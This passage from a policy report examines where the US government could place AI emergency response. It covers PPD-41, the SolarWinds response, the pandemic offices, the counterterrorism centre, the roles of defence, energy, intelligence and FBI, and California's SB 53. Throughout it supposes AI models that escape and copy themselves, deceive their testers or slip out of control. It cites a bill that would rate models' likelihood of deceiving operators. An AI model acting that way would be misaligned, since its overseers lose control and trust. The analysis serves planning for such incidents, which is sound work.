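The technology outages of November 2026 tested this arrangement, although no AI system had escaped. On 18 November Clayton told the House homeland security committee that the failures were separate incidents caused by maintenance and technical changes. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said DHS was arranging a call with industry. He suggested that companies warn customers before installing large patches, according to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026). Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer thought the timing "too coincidental". He asked for an independent team of intelligence professionals to challenge the official explanation and report to Congress by 1 December.

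The administration had a senior official who could explain what had happened and who answered questions in public. Gold Eagle's job included coordinating patches, so it is less encouraging that four months after its launch Mullin, the homeland security secretary, was still proposing that companies start talking to their customers about them. It isn't clear whether those patches went through the clearinghouse.

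Cairncross lost his job the next day. A source close to the White House told Reuters he had been "fired", according to The Straits Times' *Trump ousts cyber director after tech outages spark criticism*. Others called the departure amicable. Axios first reported that he wanted to leave before a Democratic Senate made it harder to confirm a successor. White House officials said Stephen Miller, the new chief of staff, had pushed for the change because Cairncross lacked cyber credentials. Trump later told reporters that he "didn't think that person was good enough", according to Townhall (2026). No one has produced evidence that Cairncross's decisions caused the outages.

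His removal shows how much a coordinator's position depends on a few people. The task force was to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Within seven weeks Miller had replaced Wiles, and the official who had carried out the June order was gone. Several senior people had already left the cyber director's office, including Thomas Lind, a former policy adviser who joined OpenAI in October, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Replaces Cyber Chief as Stephen Miller Reportedly Pushes Him Out*.

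Kirsten Davies, the president's choice for the post, can't act as director while she awaits confirmation, a White House official told MeriTalk. She is advising the office in the meantime. Clayton therefore leads the intelligence agencies, the AI task force and the cyber director's office. *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) described a "leadership vacuum". Combining the jobs has some advantage, because decisions that involve all three don't require negotiation between separate officials. But one person has limited time, and in an AI emergency the president would want his intelligence chief to brief him just when the other two jobs needed most attention.

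The November reorganisation is to bring the cyber director's office and the other White House cyber teams under the two security councils, which could give the coordinator more support. The White House says it is quickly hiring more experts for the teams. Cyber staff should find it easier to get the president's attention if they work beside the people who handle wars and terrorist attacks.

A function run by National Security Council staff would face less oversight, however. Congress created the cyber director's office, and its director needs Senate confirmation. Council staff don't need confirmation, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1996 that the council isn't subject to the Freedom of Information Act. The president can't abolish the director's office without Congress, but he could keep it in name and have the council's staff do the work. The council's size is also unstable. In May 2025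 the White House put more than 100 council staff on leave.

### The cyber precedent

The government already has a plan for responding to emergencies that cross departments, and it doesn't depend on a single lead agency. President Obama set it out in July 2016 in Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), published as the White House's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016). The directive divides the response to a cyber incident into three lines of effort that proceed at the same time, and gives each one a lead agency:

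- Threat response means investigating the incident, collecting evidence and stopping whoever is responsible. The Justice Department leads, through the FBI and a joint investigative task force.
- Asset response means helping victims protect their systems and finding others at risk. DHS leads, through what is now CISA.
- Intelligence support means building a shared picture of the threat. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads, through its cyber threat centre.

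An agency that is itself a victim also has to manage the effects on its own work. The FBI and CISA can start without waiting for a White House meeting because the directive already assigns their jobs.

Officials next have to decide how serious the incident is. Federal cyber centres use a common scale for this, which the White House released with the directive.

| Level | Name | Likely effect on the country |
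|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | None that matters, or the report is unconfirmed |
| 1 | Low | Harm is unlikely |
| 2 | Medium | Harm is possible |
| 3 | High | Demonstrable harm is likely |
| 4 | Severe | Significant harm is likely |
| 5 | Emergency | An imminent threat to widespread essential services, stable government or lives |

An incident at level 3 or above counts as a significant cyber incident and can trigger closer coordination. The harm may be to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. Officials rate an incident by what is likely to happen, so they can use the scale in the first hour, which they can't do with Stix and colleagues' damage threshold.

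For a significant incident, the government can form a unified coordination group. Senior White House committees can order one, or at least two of the agencies involved can request one. It normally includes the three lead agencies and any department responsible for an affected industry, and it can bring in private companies. The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) makes the president's cybersecurity coordinator, or an equivalent successor, chair of a separate Cyber Response Group, which handles policy questions. The coordination group plans the work, but each agency keeps its own powers and chain of command unless agency heads agree otherwise. The group disbands when the incident no longer needs special coordination.

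### How the plan worked after SolarWinds

The government used this plan after Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds Orion, a program that many organisations use to manage their networks. About 18,000 customers installed a compromised update. The hackers then broke further into the networks of a much smaller number, including nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

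FireEye, a private security firm, discovered the operation after the hackers broke into its network, and the news became public on 13 December 2020. That night CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the affected software. Three days later the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced a unified coordination group. In early January the group's members said publicly that the hackers were probably Russian and appeared to be spying.

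The fastest useful action therefore came from an agency with a statutory power, before the interagency group was announced. The group helped the agencies compare evidence and make joint statements, but GAO later found that sharing information among them had often been slow and difficult. In February 2021 the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee wrote to the heads of the FBI, CISA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, calling the response "disjointed and disorganized" and urging the agencies to name a clear leader. The White House then said that Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, was leading the response.

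SolarWinds was a spying operation that had gone unnoticed for months, so a delay of three days probably did little extra harm, but a model that is copying itself could spread much further in that time. The case suggests that a team of equals benefits from a White House official who can settle disputes, even when the directive has divided the work clearly. The government stood the group down in April 2021 and has used the same method since, including for Chinese intrusions into telephone networks in 2024.

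PPD-41 still appears to be in force. A presidential directive normally lasts until a president revokes or replaces it, and the White House has announced neither. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2024), a draft update of the plan that carries out the directive, still relied on it. But DiMolfetta, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported in *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* that the Trump administration planned to re-examine the directive.

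Parts of the directive are also out of date. The White House abolished the cybersecurity coordinator's post in 2018, so someone has to decide which official is the "equivalent successor" who chairs the Cyber Response Group. In August 2025 the intelligence director's office announced plans to fold its cyber threat centre into other units. An emergency plan that names posts and offices needs regular updates, or officials will lose time at the start of an emergency working out who now does each job.

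### Whether the cyber plan fits AI

The plan covers more AI emergencies than its name suggests. The Security Industry Association's *U.S. Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) summarises it as a plan for malicious incidents, but the directive's opening also mentions malfunction and human error. Its definition of a cyber incident covers any event that threatens computers, networks or the information on them, and doesn't require a human attacker. An AI agent that broke into a stranger's server would probably qualify even if nobody had told it to. A model that deceived its testers in a laboratory might not, and neither would one that helped a user make a pathogen.

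No agency in the three lines of effort is responsible for examining the model. The FBI would look for a culprit and CISA would help the victims, but neither is the right body to judge whether the model had copied itself or would do so again. The White House could add a fourth line of effort, led by CAISI, with a short amendment to the directive. That would be much quicker than passing a law, and would let CAISI's testers start work without waiting for an invitation.

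The developer's place in the group would be more awkward. After a normal cyberattack, the private companies that join a coordination group are victims or security experts. In an AI emergency, the company that knows most about the model may also be responsible for what it did. Its engineers would have to explain the failure in front of the FBI, which leads the investigation. The group could separate technical calls from the criminal inquiry, but the company's lawyers would want that separation in writing before the emergency.

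### The pandemic offices

A president can easily create a White House office after a scare and close it once the scare has passed. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic, President Obama appointed Ron Klain, a political aide with no medical background, to coordinate the American response. Obama's National Security Council later set up a directorate for global health security and biodefense so that the next president wouldn't have to improvise. In May 2018 John Bolton, then national security adviser, merged it into a directorate that also dealt with weapons of mass destruction, and the health directorate's head left the government.

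COVID-19 arrived less than two years later. Critics blamed the closure for the slow response, while Tim Morrison, who had run the merged directorate, said the closed office's expertise had survived and the new structure worked better. It is hard to tell who was right, since the mistakes of early 2020 included faulty tests from a health agency and decisions by the president. A separate directorate might have warned him sooner, but he could still have ignored the warning.

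To make the next office last, Congress created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy by statute in December 2022. The office opened in 2023, and Wasil and colleagues suggested it in 2024 as inspiration for an AI emergency unit. The office had about 20 staff under President Biden but none by mid-2025, under President Trump. The law that created it remained in force, but the president chose not to fill its posts.

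CISA fared better because it still had enough staff after its cuts to answer calls and issue directives. A department has career staff, regional offices and contracts, which take time to dismantle. A White House office of 20 people can empty in a few months as appointees leave and borrowed staff return to their agencies. Congress could require annual reports or set aside money for an AI emergency office, but it can't make a president listen to the director.

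The cyber director's office has lasted longer, though with gaps. None of its three confirmed directors stayed for two years. The office had no confirmed director for about ten months in 2023 and for more than six months in 2025. Five years after Congress created the office, CSC 2.0 (2026), which continues the work of the congressional commission that proposed the post, was still asking for a director "with real budget and authority".

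### A joint centre with its own statute

The National Counterterrorism Center has proved more durable. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA knew that two future hijackers had links to al-Qaeda and that at least one had a US visa, but it was slow to tell the FBI. President Bush created the centre by executive order in August 2004, and Congress wrote it into law that December. Analysts from the CIA, the FBI and other agencies now work together there and can see one another's databases.

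The centre's director, who needs Senate confirmation, has an unusual chain of command under the law, reporting to the Director of National Intelligence on analysis and to the president on plans for joint operations. The centre can propose which agency should do what, but the law bars the director from directing counterterrorism operations, because Congress wanted better coordination without letting an intelligence official command soldiers or police.

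Sharing an office didn't guarantee that analysts would connect the information they had. In November 2009 a Nigerian banker told the American embassy in Abuja that he feared his son was involved with extremists. The son, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, boarded a flight to Detroit on Christmas Day with a bomb in his underwear. It failed to explode properly, and passengers overpowered him. The Senate intelligence committee identified 14 failures across the government and found that the centre wasn't organised well enough to do its job. The centre then set up teams mainly to follow up leads, which suggests that nobody had clearly been responsible for doing so before.

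An AI centre on this model could put CAISI's testers, CISA's network defenders and FBI agents in the same room. They would get to know one another before an emergency, and a developer would have one number to call. Congress could give the centre a right to see models and activity logs, and let its director act for a few hours while a secretary or the president considered a longer order. That power to act would go well beyond what the counterterrorism centre has.

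Staffing would be the main difficulty. The counterterrorism centre could borrow from agencies that employed thousands of analysts, but CAISI is so small that lending ten people to a joint centre would seriously weaken its testing. It might make more sense to build the centre around CAISI than to create another institution that competes for the same experts.

A president can set up a lighter version without Congress. In August 2026 Trump told the National Coordination Center of the Homeland Security Task Force to run cyber operations against foreign criminal organisations. The programme has two executive directors, one from the Justice Department and one from DHS, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). Giving both departments a director should make them more willing to contribute. But this arrangement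 could be dangerous in an AI emergency, because if the directors disagreed about whether to isolate a data centre, they would have to ask someone else to decide.

### Speed, pressure and oversight

The White House can act quickly when the president is paying attention. The Situation Room has staff on duty day and night and secure lines to every national security agency, so its staff can receive a warning and wake senior officials. The president could then call a developer's chief executive and ask the company to switch off a model. Most executives would probably agree, since the government buys their products and can restrict their exports.

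A telephone request from the White House might work faster than any shutdown order, but the safeguards in H.R. 9917 would cover only formal orders. The request would have no standard of evidence, no expiry date and no clear route to a court. A company with good connections might also persuade the president to wait.

The same dependence on the president causes delay when he is busy or doubtful. A war or a banking crisis could take up his advisers' time, and few people would want to disturb him about an odd test result, which is what an early warning of an AI emergency is likely to look like. This makes the White House a poor place to sort such warnings. Even a well-run office there would need an agency with specialists to handle routine reports and decide which ones to send to the White House.

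Congress has had difficulty with this kind of office before. After 11 September, President Bush appointed Tom Ridge as his homeland security adviser to coordinate dozens of agencies. Ridge had a small staff and no control over the agencies' budgets. In 2002 he declined to testify formally before a Senate committee because he was a presidential adviser, which annoyed senators of both parties. Bush proposed a full department that June, and Congress created DHS in November. Ridge became its first secretary, with a budget, legal powers and a duty to answer to Congress.

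Congress can question Clayton more easily than it could Ridge because Clayton also holds a Senate-confirmed post, and he appeared before the House committee during the outages. If a later president gave the AI task force to an ordinary White House aide, Congress could lose that access. It could prevent that loss by requiring Senate confirmation for whoever leads the federal response, while leaving the president free to overrule that person.

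## Fixing the roles of defence, energy, intelligence and law enforcement agencies

Wherever the emergency function is placed, it will have to rely on agencies that do secret or coercive work. Cyber Command can disable a server abroad, the Energy Department can test a model against nuclear secrets, the intelligence agencies can find out which state stole a model, and the FBI can get a warrant. The law limits what each agency may do inside the country, so a plan should specify in advance which agency leads, which supports and which only needs to be informed.

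### Defence

An escaped model might copy itself to a rented server in a country that won't help. Cyber Command has people trained to break into that server and disable the copy, but none of the civilian bodies that could house the emergency function does. The effect may not last. In autumn 2020 Cyber Command reportedly disrupted TrickBot, a network of computers that criminals had hijacked, but the criminals soon had much of it working again.

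Inside the country, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress allows it. Cyber Command's specialists could probably still help remove a rogue copy if a cloud company asked for assistance and a civilian agency ran the operation, but they couldn't force their way into an unwilling company's data centre on a general's orders. The best-known exception, the Insurrection Act, deals with rebellion and violence, so it would be a poor fit for runaway software. Congress has also made narrower exceptions that let the Attorney General ask for military help with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and it could write a similar one for AI.

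The NSA, part of the Defense Department, opened an AI Security Center in 2023. The centre can draw on classified knowledge of how foreign states attack networks, which CAISI mostly has to get from other agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, directs the Defense Department, the Energy Department, the intelligence director and the NSA's centre to form partnerships with willing companies. These may include joint red-team exercises, help with vetting staff and better protection for data centres. The NSA and the intelligence director must also write standard methods for testing AI in national security work. The NSA director can already give binding security orders to agencies that run classified or military networks, so he could probably order them to disconnect a misbehaving model.

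The public text of the June memorandum doesn't assign AI emergency response to any agency. It defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term again. The definition covers degraded performance and lost or leaked data, so it fits poorly with a model that performs very well while pursuing a goal of its own. A classified annex, due in early September, may assign the work, but most developers couldn't read it.

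The Pentagon's AI steering committee is also a planning body. The 2026 defence policy act required the department to form it by April 2026 to study very advanced AI, including how to govern the technology and limit its risks. The committee's findings could improve the military's own rules, but it has no authority over civilian companies.

Military bases rely on local power and water, which gives the armed forces a further reason to follow a domestic emergency. *CISA, Army Partner to Strengthen Defense Critical Infrastructure Cyber Resilience* (Jamison, 2026) describes a working group through which CISA and the Army met local leaders at Fort Bragg in May to discuss protecting military sites. A civilian lead agency can use such a group to learn which utilities the military can't do without. At home, the Pentagon should lead only on its own networks and support a civilian agency everywhere else.

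### Energy

To check whether a model's advice on building a nuclear bomb is correct, a tester has to know the right answer, which is secret. The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the nuclear stockpile, has both the answer and the classified computers to run the test on. The department's 17 national laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to the findings in the *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 Senate bill. The Atomic Energy Act restricts who may see nuclear weapons information, so the department can't freely share its test questions with CAISI or a developer.

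The Department of Energy also has a good model for keeping experts on call. The Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST) grew out of a 1974 case in which an extortionist threatened to set off a nuclear bomb in Boston and the authorities struggled to organise a search. Many of its members have ordinary jobs at the national laboratories. They train together, keep equipment packed and leave at short notice when the FBI needs to know whether a device is real. They advise the FBI, which runs the investigation. The early threats turned out to be hoaxes, but the team was still useful because officials don't have to evacuate a city if they can quickly rule out a bomb.

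An AI version could put CAISI's testers, laboratory scientists and outside engineers on a rota. The June memorandum takes a first step by directing the government's personnel office to start setting up a reserve of outside AI experts, in coordination with DHS. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) notes that the memorandum does not explain the mechanism or the terms on which private-sector staff would take part.

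Those terms will be harder to write than NEST's. People who know how to design nuclear weapons mostly work in government laboratories and hold clearances, while most people who know how to train frontier models work for the companies that build them. An emergency could therefore require a reservist to judge an employer's product or a rival's. The reserve would need rules on conflicts of interest and trade secrets, and its members would need clearances long before an emergency.

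Unlike CISA, the Energy secretary has an emergency power over some private companies. Under a 2015 law, after the president declares a grid security emergency, the secretary can order utilities to take protective measures for up to 15 days at a time. The department's emergency office, CESER, works with power companies in normal times and would help carry out such an order. But the secretary probably couldn't use this law to cut power to a data centre just because a rogue model was running there, since the measures have to protect or restore the grid's reliability. The law's cyber provision also requires a "malicious act", which describes an attack better than an accident.

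Energy should therefore lead on the grid and on nuclear assessments, and lend its scientists and computers for other emergencies.

### The Senate bill that would put testing in Energy

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want to give the Department of Energy a much larger role. Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), would give the department 90 days to set up a testing programme for systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused couldn't release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

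The programme would estimate how likely each model was to escape control, deceive its operators or help an enemy make weapons. It would recommend containment procedures and contingency plans. The secretary would have 360 days to recommend to Congress a permanent system of federal oversight. The programme would also develop options, including nationalisation, for managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

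Access to a model's weights and test results is the most valuable part for an emergency function. A department that already held them could start examining a problem at once, without waiting for the developer to cooperate. The bill might also give the secretary some indirect leverage, because a developer that refused to hand over information during an emergency would breach its duty to take part and could no longer lawfully offer the model to customers.

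But the bill doesn't create a power to shut systems down or require developers to report incidents unprompted. A model that failed every test could still go on sale, since the ban applies only to developers that don't take part. The bill defines loss of control to cover any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which would include a chatbot that ignored a request for a short answer. Such a broad definition is tolerable in a programme that collects data, but Congress couldn't use it to trigger a shutdown.

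The bill also provides no new money, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) noted. The *Review* called the scheme de facto regulation because it requires developers to give Energy information and penalises them for refusing. This seems right, and it means Energy would have the same problem as CAISI in keeping developers' trust, with less experience of working with them.

Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no action after 29 September 2025, when the Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on one of their AI bills in September 2026, but they have written more than one together, so the report isn't evidence that S. 2938 was advancing.

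The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. A reintroduced version would have sponsors from both parties, but committees could fight over jurisdiction. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their jurisdictions. A bill that moved AI testing from Commerce to Energy could meet similar resistance.

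### Intelligence

The intelligence agencies may be the first to learn that a foreign state plans to steal a model or has already stolen one. Clayton, as Director of National Intelligence, oversees their budget and is the president's principal intelligence adviser, according to Financial Express. Under the June memorandum, he must give priority to foreign AI that threatens the United States. He can warn the president about it the same day. His agencies may have little to contribute if a model escapes from a laboratory in California.

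US law deliberately directs the CIA and NSA at foreign targets. The National Security Act of 1947 denies the CIA police powers and any internal security role. To wiretap a target in the United States for foreign intelligence, an agency normally needs an order from a special court and reason to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. An escaped American model would be neither unless a foreign state had taken control of it, and it would probably be running on an American company's servers. So the NSA couldn't simply monitor the country's data centres for copies. The owners could search their own machines, or a judge could give the FBI a warrant.

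The future of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, one of the main powers for watching foreigners, is also uncertain. It let the NSA collect foreigners' messages from American companies, but lapsed on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to agree on a renewal. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expected surveillance to continue under existing certifications through March 2027. If Congress still hasn't acted by then, the agencies could find it harder to trace a stolen model through foreign spies' communications.

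An emergency would tempt officials to stretch these limits, and current policy does little to help them resist. The privacy group EPIC complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the June memorandum tells agencies to respect Americans' rights but barely explains how. An emergency plan could at least list which searches need a judge's approval and which judge is on call after hours.

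Clayton's role as chair of the Super Intelligence Force, where he coordinates a policy of keeping America ahead in AI, complicates his job as intelligence director. The analysts he oversees may have to report that an American company's model is dangerous, or that the policy has made a theft more likely. The law requires intelligence to be objective and independent of political considerations, so intelligence chiefs usually try to stay out of policy disputes. With one person in both posts, the president may hear only one view of an event when he needs two.

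The combination does have a practical benefit. After consulting the agency concerned, the intelligence director can order declassification of information about intelligence sources and methods, so Clayton could warn a developer faster than most White House officials could. The president could keep that benefit and reduce the risk by letting a senior analyst brief him on AI events without going through the task force. The intelligence agencies should hear about every serious event and help when it may have a foreign link, but they shouldn't lead the domestic response.

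### Law enforcement

The FBI leads the investigation of cyber incidents under PPD-41. It also has a lawful way into American computers that the military and the intelligence agencies lack, and with a judge's approval it can use that access to contain an incident as well as to collect evidence. Between August 2024 and January 2025, the FBI used nine warrants to delete PlugX, a Chinese spying tool, from about 4,200 computers in the United States.

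The PlugX operation would be hard to repeat against an escaped model. It took months and relied on a command that made the malware delete itself. An escaped model would probably have no such command, so law enforcement would have to find its files and delete them without damaging the owner's server.

A warrant also needs a suspected crime. The main computer-crime law punishes people who break into computers intentionally. If an AI agent broke in without anyone at the company intending it, prosecutors might struggle to identify an offence. A judge might still approve a warrant before anyone knows what happened, but a national plan shouldn't rely on that uncertainty. Congress could create an emergency warrant that allows officials to remove AI systems regardless of anyone's intent.

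An investigation can also get in the way of containment. FBI agents may want to leave a server running to see who is controlling the model, while CISA wants it switched off. Grand jury secrecy can stop prosecutors from telling engineers what a witness said. The FBI should lead the investigation, but an official outside the FBI should be able to overrule it when gathering evidence conflicts with containment.

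The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force adds another layer above the investigators. Attorney General Todd Blanche set it up by memorandum on 13 October 2026, three weeks before the public announcement. According to National Law Review, its six tasks are to:

- organise the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI;
- stop investigations by different offices from interfering with each other;
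- recommend enforcement priorities;
- serve as the main contact with the White House task force and, where appropriate, other agencies;
- take over the work of an earlier AI task force and coordinate the lawsuits that the department brings;
- write guidance for prosecutors and advise on legislation.

Under the memorandum, prosecutors and other parts of the department should also notify the task force, when it asks, before they open an AI investigation and again before they bring charges or settle a case. According to ExecutiveGov, they can skip this step if there is an imminent threat to public safety or a risk of losing evidence, and the process isn't supposed to slow cases down. National Law Review found no separate approval requirement, but warned that notification naturally tends to slow investigations and gives companies' lawyers another place to make their case.

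The exception for imminent threats should be enough in the first hours of an emergency, because a model that is breaking into servers plainly poses one. The rules may matter more months later, when the department decides whether to charge a large AI developer. The task force that recommends enforcement priorities must also advise on how to promote AI without burdensome regulation.

The Justice Department group's relations with the states could be awkward too. It absorbed an earlier task force, created by a January 2026 memorandum. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reported that the task force's purpose was to fight state AI laws in court. In an emergency, the group might need quick help from a state it was suing. The lead agency should have its own line to state emergency offices so that warnings don't have to pass through the Justice Department.

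Each agency's role should depend on the kind of event. In the arrangement below, the civilian lead agency would direct the overall response in every case except the last.

| Event | Defence, including the NSA | Energy | Intelligence | Justice and the FBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model escapes inside the country | Support on request | Lend scientists | Hear about it | Lead the investigation |
| Foreign spies steal a model | Lead any military action abroad | Hear about it | Help trace the thieves | Lead the investigation |
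| An AI failure threatens the power grid | Protect bases | Lead work with utilities | Hear about it | Support |
| A model helps someone design a nuclear weapon | Support | Lead the technical assessment | Look for foreign links | Lead the investigation |
| A model misbehaves on a military network | Lead | Support | Support | Hear about it |

### Who tests which model

The government once clearly divided the work of testing AI models among agencies, but not the work of responding to emergencies. The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) made the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, the main contact for developers and put it in charge of voluntary, unclassified tests. The NSA was to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The Department of Energy was to handle nuclear and radiological risks, and had to finish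 its first evaluation of a model within 30 days of getting access to it.

Two rules connected these separate efforts. Any agency that tested a model had to share the results with the institute within 30 days, subject to the protection of secrets. If an agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute, rather than the agency, would normally tell the developer.

The June 2026 memorandum rescinded all of this. It went to 15 officials, but not to the Commerce secretary. Some of the old arrangement survives in practice because CAISI still has its agreements with developers and chairs the TRAINS taskforce. The public documents of 2026 only loosely replace other parts.

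| Job | October 2024 memorandum | Public position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified tests | AI Safety Institute leads | CAISI continues under voluntary agreements |
| Classified cyber tests | NSA, in coordination with the institute | Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop them; the NSA director designates covered models |
| Nuclear tests | Energy leads | Neither June document names a lead |
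| Classified chemical and biological tests | Energy, DHS and the institute plan them together | Neither June document names a lead |
| Sharing results inside government | With the institute within 30 days | No general deadline |
| Telling a developer about a danger | The institute is the main channel | No single channel |

The June executive order doesn't mention the Department of Energy, although the department can join through a general clause on coordination with other agencies. The June memorandum says agencies should coordinate their dealings with industry "when practicable". There may be more detail that isn't public. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House had shared a draft of the order's voluntary framework with developers by 27 July, but hadn't published it by the end of the month.

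The loss of the two connecting rules matters most in an emergency. If NSA testers found a dangerous ability that CAISI had missed, no public rule would require the NSA to tell CAISI by a set date. A developer could get different advice from three agencies, or none at all. The president could restore both rules with a short memorandum, but the deadline in an emergency should be one hour rather than 30 days.

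### Findings too secret to use

Agencies share the results of the June order's classified hacking tests with developers "as appropriate", according to the Federal Register. Secrecy is justified because an attacker who learned that a model can take over a particular type of water pump would know which pump to try. But the developer's engineers and the water company's staff are the ones who can fix the problem, and most of them have no security clearance. Many AI researchers are foreign citizens, who generally can't get one.

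The simplest remedy is to write an unclassified version at the same time as the secret one. In May 2023 the NSA, CISA and the FBI published the commands that Chinese hackers were using to hide in American infrastructure, and the traces to look for, so that utilities could search their own networks. Writing a second version takes analysts' time when they have least of it. The unclassified version also leaves out details that engineers may want, and shows the attacker some of what the government knows.

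Agencies could also arrange security clearances in advance for a few people at each developer and large utility. The partnerships in the June memorandum may include help with vetting staff, but the memorandum doesn't guarantee clearances. Vetting can take months, and a cleared engineer may be unable to tell colleagues why they must rewrite part of a system that night. A small water company may have no suitable employee to put forward for clearance.

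The 2015 grid law has a quicker option. When the Energy secretary issues an emergency order, the government can give key staff at the affected utilities temporary access to classified information about the emergency. Congress could extend this to AI developers and cloud companies. Doing so would increase the risk of leaks, and the people involved would still need a secure place to discuss the information.

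The government can sometimes help a company use classified knowledge without revealing it. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it had worked with the NNSA on a filter that detects dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons. The NNSA provided a list of warning signs that Anthropic's staff could use without learning the classified information behind it. Such a tool takes months to build, so it suits dangers that officials have already foreseen.

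In the first hour, the agency may have to tell a company what to do and explain later. A company can act on "block this account" or "disconnect this server" without knowing how the NSA found the problem. But the company can't check the agency's reasoning, and its customers may suffer if the agency is wrong. A law that allowed such orders should let a judge see the secret evidence within a day or two and require the government to give the company as full an explanation as it safely can.

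### When an agency uses the model it must judge

The White House memorandum directs the military and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models quickly and widely. The more they rely on a model, the more they lose if it goes offline. Some of these agencies also help judge whether a model is dangerous. The NSA, whose director designates covered models, may be using those models for its own work.

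The NSA has faced a similar conflict over software flaws. It reportedly kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for more than five years because its hackers found it so useful. It warned Microsoft only after somebody had stolen the tool that exploited the flaw. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack used that tool to spread around the world, and British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. Later that year the White House published rules under which several agencies decide together whether to disclose a flaw.

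A similar board could decide whether a model that the military uses is safe to keep running. Its members would have different interests, so the NSA couldn't decide alone, though it would probably still supply much of the evidence. Because a board takes time to meet, it would be better suited to decisions that can wait, such as whether to keep using a model with a worrying test result, than to those that have to be made in an hour.

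An agency can sometimes be a good judge of the equipment it uses. The office in charge of the Navy's nuclear reactors belongs to both the Navy and the Energy Department, and its director normally serves for eight years, which gives some protection from pressure by commanders who want a ship at sea. The Navy says it has never had a reactor accident. But the office enforces engineering standards developed over decades, and no comparable standards exist for judging whether a frontier model is deceptive.

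The June memorandum also creates a conflict over who can shut down an AI system. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system the military depends on unless the government knows and approves. The rule has a sensible purpose, since a pilot shouldn't lose a tool mid-mission over a contract dispute. But the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the power to shut down their systems, so a developer could face both demands. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren was demanding hearings on the risks of the rush to adopt AI.

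The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. A developer that saw its model behaving strangely on a military network might therefore wait for permission when it should act.

The two demands are compatible if a federal shutdown order counts as the government's approval. The memorandum doesn't name the official who gives that approval, so contracts should. They could also let a developer isolate a model for an hour on its own judgement if it warned the commander first. The military would have to pay for a second model from another supplier and practise switching to it, which fits the memorandum's call for diverse suppliers. The military would also need a reliable way to check that an order was genuine, because an enemy could otherwise forge one to disarm American forces.

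People who don't use the model could make the judgement. CAISI's testers could assess the model and the civilian lead agency could decide, though the defence secretary could appeal to the president. During the appeal, commercial copies would stay off and military copies would stay isolated except where lives depended on them. CAISI would need more cleared staff and access to military networks, and the Pentagon would have to accept that civilians could interrupt its operations.

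A new regulator would be another way to separate the agencies that use AI models from the body that judges them. Lau and colleagues cite a July Bloomberg report that the administration was considering an independent body to vet AI models, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That authority oversees American stockbrokers, whose fees fund it. A version for AI would have no military missions to protect, but its budget could depend on the companies whose models it judged.

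## How states and other countries have placed it

California's approach is close to the DHS option on a smaller scale. Under its 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, developers report serious incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The office coordinates the state's disaster response and obtains help from FEMA, according to a California Senate budget document. It also oversees the state's cybersecurity centre, so its role roughly combines those of FEMA and CISA within DHS.

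### California

The July 2025 version of SB 53 sent incident reports to California's Attorney General, who would have published an annual summary of them, according to a California Assembly analysis. By September the bill sent them to the state's emergency office, Cal OES, according to a later Assembly analysis. The change probably makes it easier for a company to report early, since the Attorney General can sue it under the same law. But Cal OES may pass reports to other state agencies, so a company can't assume that prosecutors won't see them.

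The law, published as the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), gives a developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an "appropriate" authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. The developer therefore has to decide whom to tell in the most urgent cases, and may tell another authority before Cal OES.

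Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them without authorisation, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
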